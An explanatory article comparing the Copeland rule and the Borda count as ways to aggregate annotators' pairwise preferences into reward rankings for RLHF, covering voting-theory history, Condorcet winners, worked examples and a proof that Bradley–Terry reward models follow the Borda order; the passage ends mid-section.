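# Copeland versus Borda count for aggregating human preference comparisons into a reward ranking

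## What are the Borda count and the Copeland rule?

The Borda count and the Copeland rule are two methods of turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Both come from voting theory, and both can be calculated from how many people prefer each option to each other option. The Borda count scores an option by the total number of votes it receives across all these pairwise contests, while the Copeland rule scores it by the number of contests it wins. The two rankings can be identical, but they can also put different options first. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers of language models collect pairwise preferences from many people and turn them into one score per answer.

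### From comparisons to a reward

According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers train models on human judgements of concrete outputs because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to specify in advance what would make one good. A developer takes a prompt, generates two responses, and asks an annotator which is better. Some annotators instead rank a longer list, which the developer then splits into pairs. Each record in the dataset holds a prompt, the preferred response, and the rejected one.

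No such dataset covers every response a model might write, so the developer fits a reward model: a function, learned from the comparisons, that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Write P(a over b) for the fraction of annotators who prefer response a to response b, and r(a) for the reward of a. The model assumes that

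$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal rewards imply that annotators are evenly split, and a gap of 1.1 implies that about three quarters of them prefer the response with the higher reward. Fitting the reward model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to favour responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two rewards can shift a large amount of probability from one response to the other. The order of the rewards therefore matters even when they are close.

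### Why disagreement turns fitting into voting

One can read the Bradley–Terry model as a theory of measurement, in which each response has a true quality that annotators perceive imperfectly. A 60–40 split then means one response is slightly better and 40% of annotators misjudged the pair. Annotators are interchangeable under this reading, and more comparisons bring the estimate closer to the truth. This seems reasonable when everyone applies the same standard, for instance when judging which of two summaries contains a factual error.

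It is much less reasonable when the 40% want something else. If the prompt touches on religion or politics, collecting ten times as many comparisons may only confirm that the 40% disagree. The reward model must still rank one response above the other, and the fitting procedure determines whose preferences prevail. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat reward modelling under real disagreement as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into a collective decision. The annotators are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and the training objective serves as the voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

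With only two responses, the obvious rule is to rank the one most people prefer first. But with three or more, a rule has to combine the results for different pairs into one ranking, and reasonable rules can do this differently and produce different rankings.

### Two scores from one table

Given a prompt and a set of m responses, either rule can be computed from a table with one row and one column per response. The entry in row a and column b is the pairwise vote share P(a over b). If annotators never report ties, P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to one, so half of the table determines the rest.

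The Borda count is most familiar as a rule for ballots. Each voter ranks all m candidates and gives m − 1 points to the top one, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. Preference datasets seldom contain complete rankings, so this definition would be of limited use in RLHF without an equivalent one for pairs. Fortunately there is one. The points that a response receives from a ballot equal the number of responses below it on that ballot, which is also the number of pairwise contests in which that voter sides with it. Summing over ballots or over contests therefore gives the same total. Dividing by the number of annotators turns votes into vote shares:

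$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Dividing again by m − 1 gives an average vote share and leaves the ranking unchanged. This average is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score in this way, but draw the rival from the distribution that produced the comparison data. A response that appears often in the data then carries more weight in every other response's score.

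The Copeland score is computed from the same table. Response a gets one point for each b with P(a over b) above one half, half a point for each exact tie, and nothing for a loss. This is the same as rounding every entry in the table to 1, ½ or 0 and then taking the Borda score. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* also calls the Borda score the "soft Copeland score", which fits because the Borda score uses the unrounded entries.

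The rules differ only in that Borda uses the size of each majority, while Copeland rounds it to a win or a loss. Winning a contest with 51% of the annotators gives the same Copeland point as winning with 99%, but under Borda the larger victory counts for nearly twice as much.

### An example with five annotators

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five annotators rank three one-word responses: red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two annotators rank them R, G, B, and the other three rank them B, R, G. Each row below lists the votes that one colour receives against the others.

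| Votes for | against R | against G | against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – |

Blue beats red by 3 to 2 and green by 3 to 2. Red beats green by 5 to 0. The scores follow directly.

| Response | Borda points from ballots | Borda as a sum of vote shares | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2×2 + 3×1 = 7 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 1 |
| B | 2×0 + 3×2 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 |
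| G | 2×1 + 3×0 = 2 | 0.0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 |

Borda ranks the colours red, blue, green, and Copeland ranks them blue, red, green. Red wins under Borda because it gets two more votes against green than blue does, which outweighs blue's one-vote win over red. Blue comes second under Borda even though three of the five annotators like it best. Standard reward models follow the Borda ranking, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect RLHF on these preferences to favour red.

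No set of Bradley–Terry rewards reproduces this table. Blue gets 60% against both red and green, so its reward must exceed each of theirs by about 0.4. Red and green must then have equal rewards, which implies an even split between them, although all five annotators prefer red. Any set of rewards must misstate at least one of the three contests, and choosing which to misstate, and by how much, goes beyond estimation.

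A small change to the ballots can change the Borda ranking without changing the Copeland scores. Suppose the two annotators who like red best move green above it, so that they now rank G, R, B. Nobody has changed their mind about blue, and red still beats green, though only by 3 to 2, so the Copeland scores stay the same. The Borda points become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, which moves blue into first place.

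If one of blue's three supporters in the original ballots switches to R, B, G, red wins the direct contest 3 to 2. The Copeland scores of red and blue then swap, so a single annotator has reversed the top of the ranking. Under Borda, the same switch moves one point from blue to red and widens red's lead to 8 against 5. In general, one changed vote in one contest always moves one Borda point, but it changes the Copeland scores only if it makes or breaks a majority or a tie.

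### Condorcet winners and majority cycles

Blue in the original example is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each other response in a head-to-head comparison. There can be at most one, since two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other. A Condorcet winner wins all m − 1 of its contests, so the Copeland rule always ranks it alone in first place, but the Borda count might not.

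A Condorcet winner need not be the first choice of most annotators, although it is in the colour example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates, A, B, C and D, in which only six voters put C first. C is still the Condorcet winner, because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B also beats A by 13 to 8, but it beats D by 21 to 0. The Borda totals are 44 for B and 38 for C, because B's larger win over D outweighs its one-vote loss to C.

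The rules also disagree about the last two places in this election. D beats A by 13 to 8, so it ranks above A under Copeland, but A has 24 Borda points to D's 20. A loses every contest but gets eight votes in each, while D gets none against B. The complete rankings are C, B, D, A under Copeland and B, C, A, D under Borda. The lower places can matter for a reward model as well as the winner, because it scores every response.

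Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with three annotators. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, while Bob ranks them green, red, blue and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, which forms a majority cycle. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but no ranking of the three colours can agree with all three majorities.

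Borda and Copeland still produce scores in such a case, since both only add up numbers. Each colour gets 3 Borda points and 1 Copeland point, a three-way tie under both rules. With more responses, the two rules can disagree even inside a cycle. Suppose two annotators rank four responses a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, d, a, and one ranks them d, a, b, c. Copeland gives a and b two points each, while Borda puts b ahead of a by 11 to 8. Ties are common under the Copeland rule because its scores can only be whole or half numbers between 0 and m − 1. Adding more annotators with the same mix of opinions does not break them.

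### Where the two rules come from

Both rules are much older than their names. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan missionary and philosopher, described what is essentially the Copeland rule in a short Latin text on electing church officials. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) translates the text and dates it to between 1274 and 1283. Sixteen electors choose a prelate from among themselves using a chart of 120 cells, one for each pair. The two people in a cell leave the hall, the others vote on which is worthier, and someone marks a dot beside the letter that stands for the winner. The winner gets one dot whatever the margin, and the person with the most dots takes office. If a pair ties, both people get a full dot, whereas the modern rule gives each half a point.

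The procedure required 120 comparisons for 16 candidates, which Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate would have taken between 10 and 20 hours. In a text of 1299, Llull replaced it with successive elimination, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. This method needs only 15 comparisons, but it is no longer the Copeland rule.

Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464), a German churchman, knew the 1299 text and probably copied out its only surviving manuscript. In the 1430s he nevertheless proposed a different method for electing the Holy Roman Emperor: one point for a last place, two for the place above it, and so on up to the top. This is the Borda count. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, believe that he rejected Llull's method deliberately, and they link the two methods to different ideas of what voting is for. Llull thought of votes as imperfect judgements about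 God's will, which an election would combine into a more reliable one. Nicholas was dealing with electors who had territorial interests to defend. In reward modelling, disagreement among annotators may likewise reflect imperfect judgements or differing interests, but the medieval proposals do not settle which rule suits which case.

The modern theory starts in Paris, where Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, presented his ideas to the Academy of Sciences in 1770. He published them in 1784. Borda criticized the ordinary method of electing whoever gets the most first-place votes. In *On elections by ballot*, he imagined 21 electors, of whom eight put A first, seven B and six C. A wins the ordinary vote, even though the other 13 electors prefer both B and C to A.

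Borda proposed awarding points by rank in equal steps, because a ballot gives no reason to place a voter's second choice nearer to the first than to the third. He also proved that the points match the votes from separate pairwise elections. With three candidates, each first place brings a candidate two pairwise votes, each second place brings one, and each third place brings none. In one example, where a last place earns one point, the candidates have 37, 42 and 47 points and 16, 21 and 26 pairwise votes, a constant difference of 21. Borda preferred ballots in practice because the number of pairwise elections grows quickly with the number of candidates. Barnett notes in *The French Connection* that the winner in this example beats both rivals head to head, and that Borda did not comment on this.

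The Marquis de Condorcet made that property the test of a good method. In his *Essay* of 1785, he replied to a proposal by a "celebrated Geometer", whom he did not name. Barnett reports the counterexample, an election with 81 voters. Candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B has 109 Borda points to A's 101. B would also win under any other scale on which a first place is worth more than a second, because B has 39 first places and 31 second places, A has 31 and 39, and they have equally many last places.

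The Copeland rule is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed it independently more than six centuries after Llull, in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function* (1951), mimeographed notes for a seminar at the University of Michigan. The older dispute over whether to elect the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner is still unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among the defenders of the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those of the Borda winner.

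## When and by how much do the two rules disagree about the Condorcet winner?

A Condorcet winner always comes first under Copeland, but its place under Borda depends on how large its wins are and on how the other responses do against each other. For a Condorcet winner c and a rival x, the gap between their Borda scores is

$$\text{Borda}(c) - \text{Borda}(x) = \big[P(c \text{ over } x) - P(x \text{ over } c)\big] + \sum_{y \neq c,\,x} \big[P(c \text{ over } y) - P(x \text{ over } y)\big]$$

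The first bracket is the direct contest, which c wins. The sum compares how c and x do against the other responses, and it is negative if x wins those contests by large enough margins. Suppose c beats each of three other responses with 55% of the votes, for a Borda score of 1.65. If x, one of the three, gets 45% against c and 90% against each of the other two, it scores 2.25, so Borda ranks it above c.

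### How far a Condorcet winner can fall

A Condorcet winner never comes last under Borda. The two vote shares in each pair add up to one, and m responses form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the Borda scores add up to m(m − 1)/2 and their average is (m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its score is above that average. Some other response must then score below the average, and so below the Condorcet winner.

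Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, uses this argument to show that two elimination methods based on Borda scores always elect the Condorcet winner. Nanson's method drops every candidate with a below-average score and recounts the ballots among those who remain, while Baldwin's drops only the lowest candidate each time. A Condorcet winner's score is above average in every round, so neither method can drop it. Borda scores are therefore enough to find the Condorcet winner if they are recalculated as candidates are dropped.

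In a single Borda count, however, a Condorcet winner can come second to last. Suppose there are five responses, and 51% of annotators rank c first and z last, while the other 49% rank c last and z just above it. Both groups are evenly split over the order of the other three responses. Then c gets 0.51 against each of the other four responses. Each of the remaining three gets 0.49 against c, 1 against z and 0.5 against each of its two peers.

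| Response | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other three | 2.49 | 2 |
| c | 2.04 | 4 |
| z | 0.49 | 0 |

Borda puts c fourth, although more than half of the annotators rank it first. In this example, c would come first only if more than 60% of them did so. In the same construction with m responses, where a fraction q of annotators rank c first and the rest rank it last, c comes second to last whenever q is below ½ + 1/(2m). If q is 51%, c comes second to last with up to 49 responses.

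Borda is not obviously wrong in such cases. Vandercruyssen describes nine voters, five of whom rank four candidates a > b > c > d, while the other four put b first and a last. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, but b wins under Borda by 22 points to 15. Every voter ranks b first or second, and Vandercruyssen thinks b has wider support than a.

### The margin that guarantees first place

How large must the wins be before Borda is certain to agree? Let q be the smallest vote share that c gets in any contest. Its Borda score is then at least (m − 1)q. A rival gets at most 1 − q against c and at most 1 in each of its other m − 2 contests. So c must come first if

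$$(m-1)\,q > (1-q) + (m-2), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

The required share is two thirds with three responses, 80% with five, eight ninths with nine, and 99% with a hundred.

Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, prove the same bound from complete rankings. An annotator who ranks c above x gives c at least one more point than x, and an annotator who ranks x above c gives x at most m − 1 more points than c. If a fraction s of annotators prefer c to x, c's average lead over x is at least s − (1 − s)(m − 1), which is positive when s exceeds 1 − 1/m. This version applies to any pair of responses, whether or not either is a Condorcet winner. The version based on vote shares applies only to a response that wins all its contests by the required margin, but it doesn't assume that any annotator has a consistent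 ranking of the whole set, so it is safer for data consisting of separate comparisons.

No smaller margin guarantees that the Condorcet winner c also wins under Borda. Suppose a fraction q of annotators rank c first and x second, and the rest rank x first and c last. Then c scores (m − 1)q and x scores (1 − q) + (m − 2), so x ties with c at q = 1 − 1/m and beats it when q is lower. With nine responses, c could take 88% of the votes in every contest and still lose to x by 7.04 to 7.12. The colour example has the same structure: blue had 60% but needed more than two thirds.

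Baharad and Nitzan also interpret the bound as a limit on the power of a united majority. Under Borda, annotators who share a favourite can guarantee it at least a tie for first place only if they make up at least 1 − 1/m of the total. Under Copeland, more than half is enough. For the long lists of responses that a language model could produce, the Borda threshold approaches unanimity. But the worst case requires a rival that every annotator ranks above all the remaining responses, and most sets of responses probably contain no such rival.

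### When the rankings coincide

Suppose a beats b directly and gets at least as large a vote share as b against every third response. Then every term in the formula for the Borda gap is zero or positive, so Borda ranks a above b. Copeland does too, because rounding the shares to wins and losses cannot reverse any of these comparisons. The rules can therefore disagree about two responses only if the loser of their direct contest gets a larger vote share than the winner against some third response.

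Copeland and Borda never disagree about the Condorcet winner if all the vote shares come from one Bradley–Terry model. A response with a higher reward has a larger predicted share against every opponent, so both rules rank the responses by reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, under this model, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner if there are no ties.

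A weaker assumption is enough. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that a Condorcet winner has the highest Borda score under strong stochastic transitivity. This is the condition that if i at least ties with j, and j at least ties with k, then i's share against k is no smaller than either of the other two shares. The argument extends to the full ranking. Suppose a beats b, and consider a third response y:

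- If b beats y, the condition makes a's share against y at least as large as b's.
- If y beats b but not a, then a again has the larger share.
- If y beats both, the condition applied to y, a and b makes y's win over b at least as large as its win over a.
- If b and y tie, the condition gives a at least half the votes against y, which is no less than b gets.

So a does at least as well as b against everyone, and both rules put it ahead.

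These assumptions must hold for the pooled vote shares. They can fail even if each annotator, or each group of annotators, follows its own Bradley–Terry model, because averaging the shares of two groups with different rewards generally does not give shares that fit a single set of rewards.

The rankings also coincide when every pair is unanimous, since there is then nothing to round. In fact the majorities need not be unanimous, only equal in size. If the preferred response gets the same share q in every contest, then

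$$\text{Borda}(a) = (1-q)(m-1) + (2q-1)\,\text{Copeland}(a)$$

and the two scores give the same order, even if the majorities form a cycle. Disagreement between the rules always requires some majorities to be larger than others.

### What each rule does in a cycle

If 45% of annotators rank three responses a > b > c, 35% rank them b > c > a, and 20% rank them c > a > b, then 65% prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. Each response wins one contest, so Copeland gives all three one point, as it does in every three-response cycle without exact pairwise ties. The Borda scores are 1.10 for a, 1.15 for b, and 0.75 for c.

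In such a cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so its Borda score is 1, plus the share of annotators who prefer it in its win, minus the share who prefer its opponent in its loss. Borda picks b as the definite winner because b beats c by so much, but 65% of the annotators prefer a to b. Whichever response a rule picks from a cycle, a majority prefers another one, which is one reason some methods return a probability distribution over the responses instead.

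The responses below a Condorcet winner can also form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, one of which beats the others with 53%, 52% and 51%. The other three form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. Copeland gives the winner 3 points and each of the others 1 point. Borda also ranks the winner first, with 1.56, but gives the others 1.52, 1.48 and 1.44. The rules agree about the best response here, but a reward model that followed Borda would also rank the other three, based on differences of a few percentage points.

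Cyclic opinions can determine who the Condorcet winner is. In *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000) list all the ballots in Condorcet's 81-voter counterexample to Borda, where A is the Condorcet winner but B has the highest Borda score.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

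Ten voters with the ranking A, B, C, ten with B, C, A and ten with C, A, B form a balanced cycle. One voter with each of the other three rankings forms another. Removing these 33 voters takes 33 points from every candidate, so the Borda gaps don't change. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 rank B first and A second and 20 rank A first and B second, so B now wins under both Copeland and Borda.

If balanced cycles should cancel out, the Borda count chose the right winner for the original 81 voters. A defender of Condorcet can reply that the 33 voters in those cycles should count like any others, and that 41 of the 81 preferred A to B. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) develops a theory that accounts for every such conflict, and every cycle, with three candidates.

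### When responses enter or leave

The set of responses being compared can matter as much as the annotators' opinions. In the five-response example, removing z lowers c's Borda score from 2.04 to 1.53 and that of each of the other three from 2.49 to 1.49. This moves c from fourth place to first, although no annotator's preferences have changed and z loses to every other response. Including z favors the other three because they each beat it unanimously, while c beats it with only 51%.

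A Condorcet winner remains one in any smaller set that contains it, so Copeland still ranks it first no matter which other responses are removed. Copeland is less stable when there is no Condorcet winner. In the three-response cycle above, removing c breaks the Copeland tie in favour of a and also reverses the Borda order of a and b, since only their direct contest remains.

*The Copeland method* (Saari and Merlin, 1996) uses geometry to characterise every way Copeland rankings can change as candidates enter or leave. It also characterises every relationship between a Copeland ranking and the rankings from positional methods, which award points by place on the ballot and include Borda. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990) lists which combinations of Borda rankings can occur together across subsets of candidates. Five candidates, for example, have 26 subsets of two or more, each with its own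 Borda ranking. The paper shows that Borda allows fewer paradoxical combinations than any other positional method. Removing z from the example above produces one that Borda still allows.

### How often Borda misses the Condorcet winner

The constructions above were designed to produce disagreement, so they show what is possible but not how often the rules disagree. Researchers have estimated the frequency by generating elections at random. The best-known figures come from Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*. Vandercruyssen later ran a larger set, with 10,000 elections for each number of candidates. Both used 25 voters and drew each voter's ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture.

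| Candidates | Elections with a Condorcet winner (Vandercruyssen) | Borda elects it (Merrill) | Borda elects it alone (Vandercruyssen) | Borda elects it alone or in a tie (Vandercruyssen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.8% | 90.8% | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 75.5% | 86.2% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 84.3% | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 33.4% | – | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The last three columns count only elections that have a Condorcet winner. As the number of candidates grows, the rate at which Borda selects that winner falls at first and then settles at around 85%. Condorcet winners also become much rarer, so the proportion of all elections in which one exists but Borda selects a different candidate hardly grows. In Merrill's runs, that proportion was between 8% and 11% for every number of candidates from three to ten.

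Without a Condorcet winner, the rules can still disagree, and Copeland often produces a tie for first place. Vandercruyssen found that with 20 candidates, Copeland and Borda chose exactly the same winner or winners in 57% of elections and shared at least one winner in 79%.

Impartial culture assumes that no candidate is better than any other in expectation and that voters' rankings are independent. Merlin and colleagues call this a rather extreme case and suggest treating its results as low estimates of how often Borda elects the Condorcet winner. For three candidates and a large electorate, they put Borda's failure rate at almost 10%. In 1.8% of such elections, every positional method elects the same candidate but the Condorcet winner is someone else, as in the 81-voter example.

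Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker, in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, instead assume that every possible division of the electorate among the six rankings of three candidates is equally likely, which allows for electorates that lean strongly one way. Their formulas imply that Borda elects the Condorcet winner in 41/45 of cases, or about 91%. It orders any given pair of candidates as the majority does in 131/144 of cases, also about 91%, but it reproduces the whole majority ranking, where there is one, in only 37/45, or 82%. The last figure is more relevant to a reward model, which has to score every response. They also find that giving second place slightly less than half the value of first place would elect the Condorcet winner more often than Borda does, but still in only about 92.5% of cases.

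The two rules agree much more often when voters' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, such as from the shortest answer to the longest, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner then always exists. In one set of 10,000 such elections with 25 voters, Vandercruyssen found that Borda elected the Condorcet winner alone in 9,642, elected it in a tie in 163, and failed to elect it in 195.

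Vandercruyssen also gives a single-peaked example in which Borda misses the Condorcet winner, c. It has 18 voters and five options, a to e, in order along the line. Eleven voters rank c immediately above d, so each gives c one more point than d. The other seven rank d first, e second and c third, so each gives d two more points than c. Option d wins by 53 to 50 because its supporters place e between d and c.

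Real elections give similar rates to the simulations. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) studies rankings from many sources, including sports results and city rankings. It reports that 86% of its elections have a Condorcet winner and that Borda elects it in 88% of these. The lowest rate for any dataset was 77%, in Formula 1 results.

The rules diverge more in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), where the options are ranking functions for a search engine. The Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of the preference tables tested. That figure includes tables without a Condorcet winner, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, but it suggests that agreement depends heavily on where the comparisons come from.

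### How often majorities form cycles

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible divisions of annotators among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. Merlin and colleagues report a slightly higher figure under impartial culture, 8.8% for a large number of annotators.

The probability rises quickly with the number of responses. For at least three annotators who choose rankings uniformly at random, Liu and colleagues prove that

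$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 m}$$

for some positive constants. They prove a bound of the same form for the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and an annotator fills the places from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay within a fixed range as the number of responses grows, and the constants then depend on that range and on the number of annotators. Under the same assumptions, Condorcet winners become rare. With three annotators, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, and with any even number of annotators roughly in proportion to 1/m.

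Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences. This is a strong reading of their theorem, for two reasons. First, they count a reward model as failing if it contradicts the majority on even one pair, and a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. Second, the Luce model contains less real disagreement than one might expect. A randomly drawn annotator prefers a to b with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), where w is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so if the weights differ, the majorities among enough annotators would follow the order of the weights, without any cycle. The theorem instead fixes the number of annotators and adds responses, so many responses have nearly equal weights and a small sample of annotators puts some of them in the wrong order.

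That is a realistic problem for preference datasets, which seldom have many annotators per pair. More data would reduce it, but would not remove a cycle between large groups with different values.

The share of elections with a Condorcet winner varies widely across datasets. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections. In 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, the share is 73.6%. In the city rankings from the 2022 real-world collection, it is 37%. An election can lack a Condorcet winner because of an exact tie rather than a cycle. Even so, the range is too wide to support a guess about language-model responses.

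### What annotator data can show so far

No one appears to have published a count of how often Condorcet winners, majority cycles or conflicts between Borda and Copeland occur in human comparisons of language-model responses. Counting them requires several people to compare the same three or more responses to the same prompt.

Most datasets also have too few annotators per pair to measure a majority reliably. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists an average of 4.0 annotators per pair for MultiPref and 3.5 for HelpSteer2. If 60% of the population prefers one response, most of a random sample of four annotators will prefer it only 48% of the time. The sample will split evenly 35% of the time and favour the other response 18% of the time. Cycles found in such data could easily be sampling errors, and real cycles could go unnoticed.

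A better source is Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 of its prompts, partly so that researchers could test methods from social choice theory. With ten annotators, the standard error on an evenly split pair is still about 16 percentage points, so a count based on these prompts would have to separate clear majorities from those that a few more annotators might reverse.

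## Why does a standard reward model rank responses by Borda count?

A standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count because the best-fitting rewards make each response's average predicted vote share equal to its average actual vote share, which is its Borda score. The predicted average rises with the reward, so a response with a higher Borda score also gets a higher reward. This argument uses only the vote shares, so it holds even when the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators badly.

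### The loss and the proof

Fitting a reward model means minimising a total called the Bradley–Terry loss. When an annotator prefers response a to response b, that comparison adds the following amount:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}\right)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is close to zero if a's reward is far above b's, about 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and roughly equal to the gap between them if b's reward is far above a's.

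To see what ranking comes out, Halpern and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the vote share of every pair is known and each response can take any reward, whatever the rewards of the others. Two independent draws from one distribution produce each pair. If D(a) is the probability of drawing a, and σ is the logistic function, the expected loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a,b} D(a)\,D(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

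A response drawn against itself counts as an even split.

The first step is to find how the loss changes with one reward, r(a). Raising it reduces the loss on votes for a over b, at a rate of P(a over b) times 1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)). It increases the loss on votes for b over a, at a rate of 1 − P(a over b) times σ(r(a) − r(b)). The products cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

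$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = D(a) \sum_b D(b)\Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - P(a \text{ over } b)\Big]$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_b D(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b) = \sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The left side is a's Borda score, its average vote share against randomly drawn opponents. The right side is the average vote share that the fitted model predicts for a.

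Let f(t) be the average vote share that the fitted model would predict for a response with reward t. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. By the equation above, Borda(a) = f(r(a)), so a has a higher Borda score than b exactly when r(a) > r(b), and responses with equal Borda scores have equal rewards.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version for a loss that also penalises large rewards. They assume that every pair is equally likely and add λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. At the minimum,

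$$\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b) = \lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

Adding one half to both sides, for a's comparison with itself, again makes the right side a single increasing function of the reward. The penalty shrinks the rewards but keeps their order. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction instead. One line of their proof has its inequality signs reversed, but the conclusion is correct. If some responses appear more often than others, the penalty must be weighted by how often each response appears. Otherwise it shrinks the rewards of rare responses more than those of common ones, which can change the order.

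The cancellation in the first step is special to the logistic function. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative based on the normal distribution, gives errors on lopsided pairs more weight than errors on close ones. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer x to y, 89.5% prefer x to z, and 70% prefer y to z. Borda count ranks y above x, 1.3 to 1.295, but a Thurstone–Mosteller fit ranks x above y. The two orders will usually be similar, but only the logistic loss gives exactly the Borda order.

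### Fitting the colour example

All five annotators in the colour example judged every pair, so the theorem applies to their votes. The solution is r(R) − r(B) = 0.31 and r(B) − r(G) = 1.24.

| Contest | Actual vote share | Predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|
| R over B | 40% | 57.6% |
| R over G | 100% | 82.4% |
| B over G | 60% | 77.6% |

The two predictions for red add up to 1.4, its Borda score. Blue's add up to 1.2 and green's to 0.4, which also match their Borda scores, although each individual prediction is off by 17.6 percentage points. With three responses and equally many votes on each pair, the errors must be equal in size because each response takes part in two contests and its two errors have to cancel.

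The fitted model predicts that red beats blue, although three of the five annotators prefer blue. Ranking blue first would fit the votes worse overall, because blue's reward would have to be at least as high as red's, which would make red's unanimous win over green harder to fit. The best fit with equal rewards for red and blue makes the five annotators' votes about 7% less probable than the unrestricted fit does. This difference compounds with more annotators. With 500 annotators divided in the same way, the votes would be almost 2,000 times less probable.

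A larger neural network would not help, because the misfit comes from using one number per response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the misfit using log-odds. The log-odds of a over b is the logarithm of the ratio of a's vote share to b's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a must add up to zero. Wills and colleagues show that the model fits if this holds for every three responses. Majority cycles violate this condition, and preferences with a consistent majority ranking can also violate it, as in the colour example.

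If a model could predict each pair separately, without having to give each response a single score, minimising the same loss would reproduce the actual vote shares, and the model would predict the majority's choice on every pair. For the colours, such a model would agree with 73% of the votes, compared with 67% for the Borda ranking. The logistic loss alone therefore does not favour Borda over the majority, and the Borda order results from combining that loss with a single score for each response.

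### From chess tournaments to RLHF

The equation behind the theorem is almost a century old. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the Bradley–Terry model to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to estimate players' strengths from the results of their games. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If n(a, b) is the number of games between a and b, Zermelo's condition for the best fit is

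$$\text{wins}(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} n(a,b)\,\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

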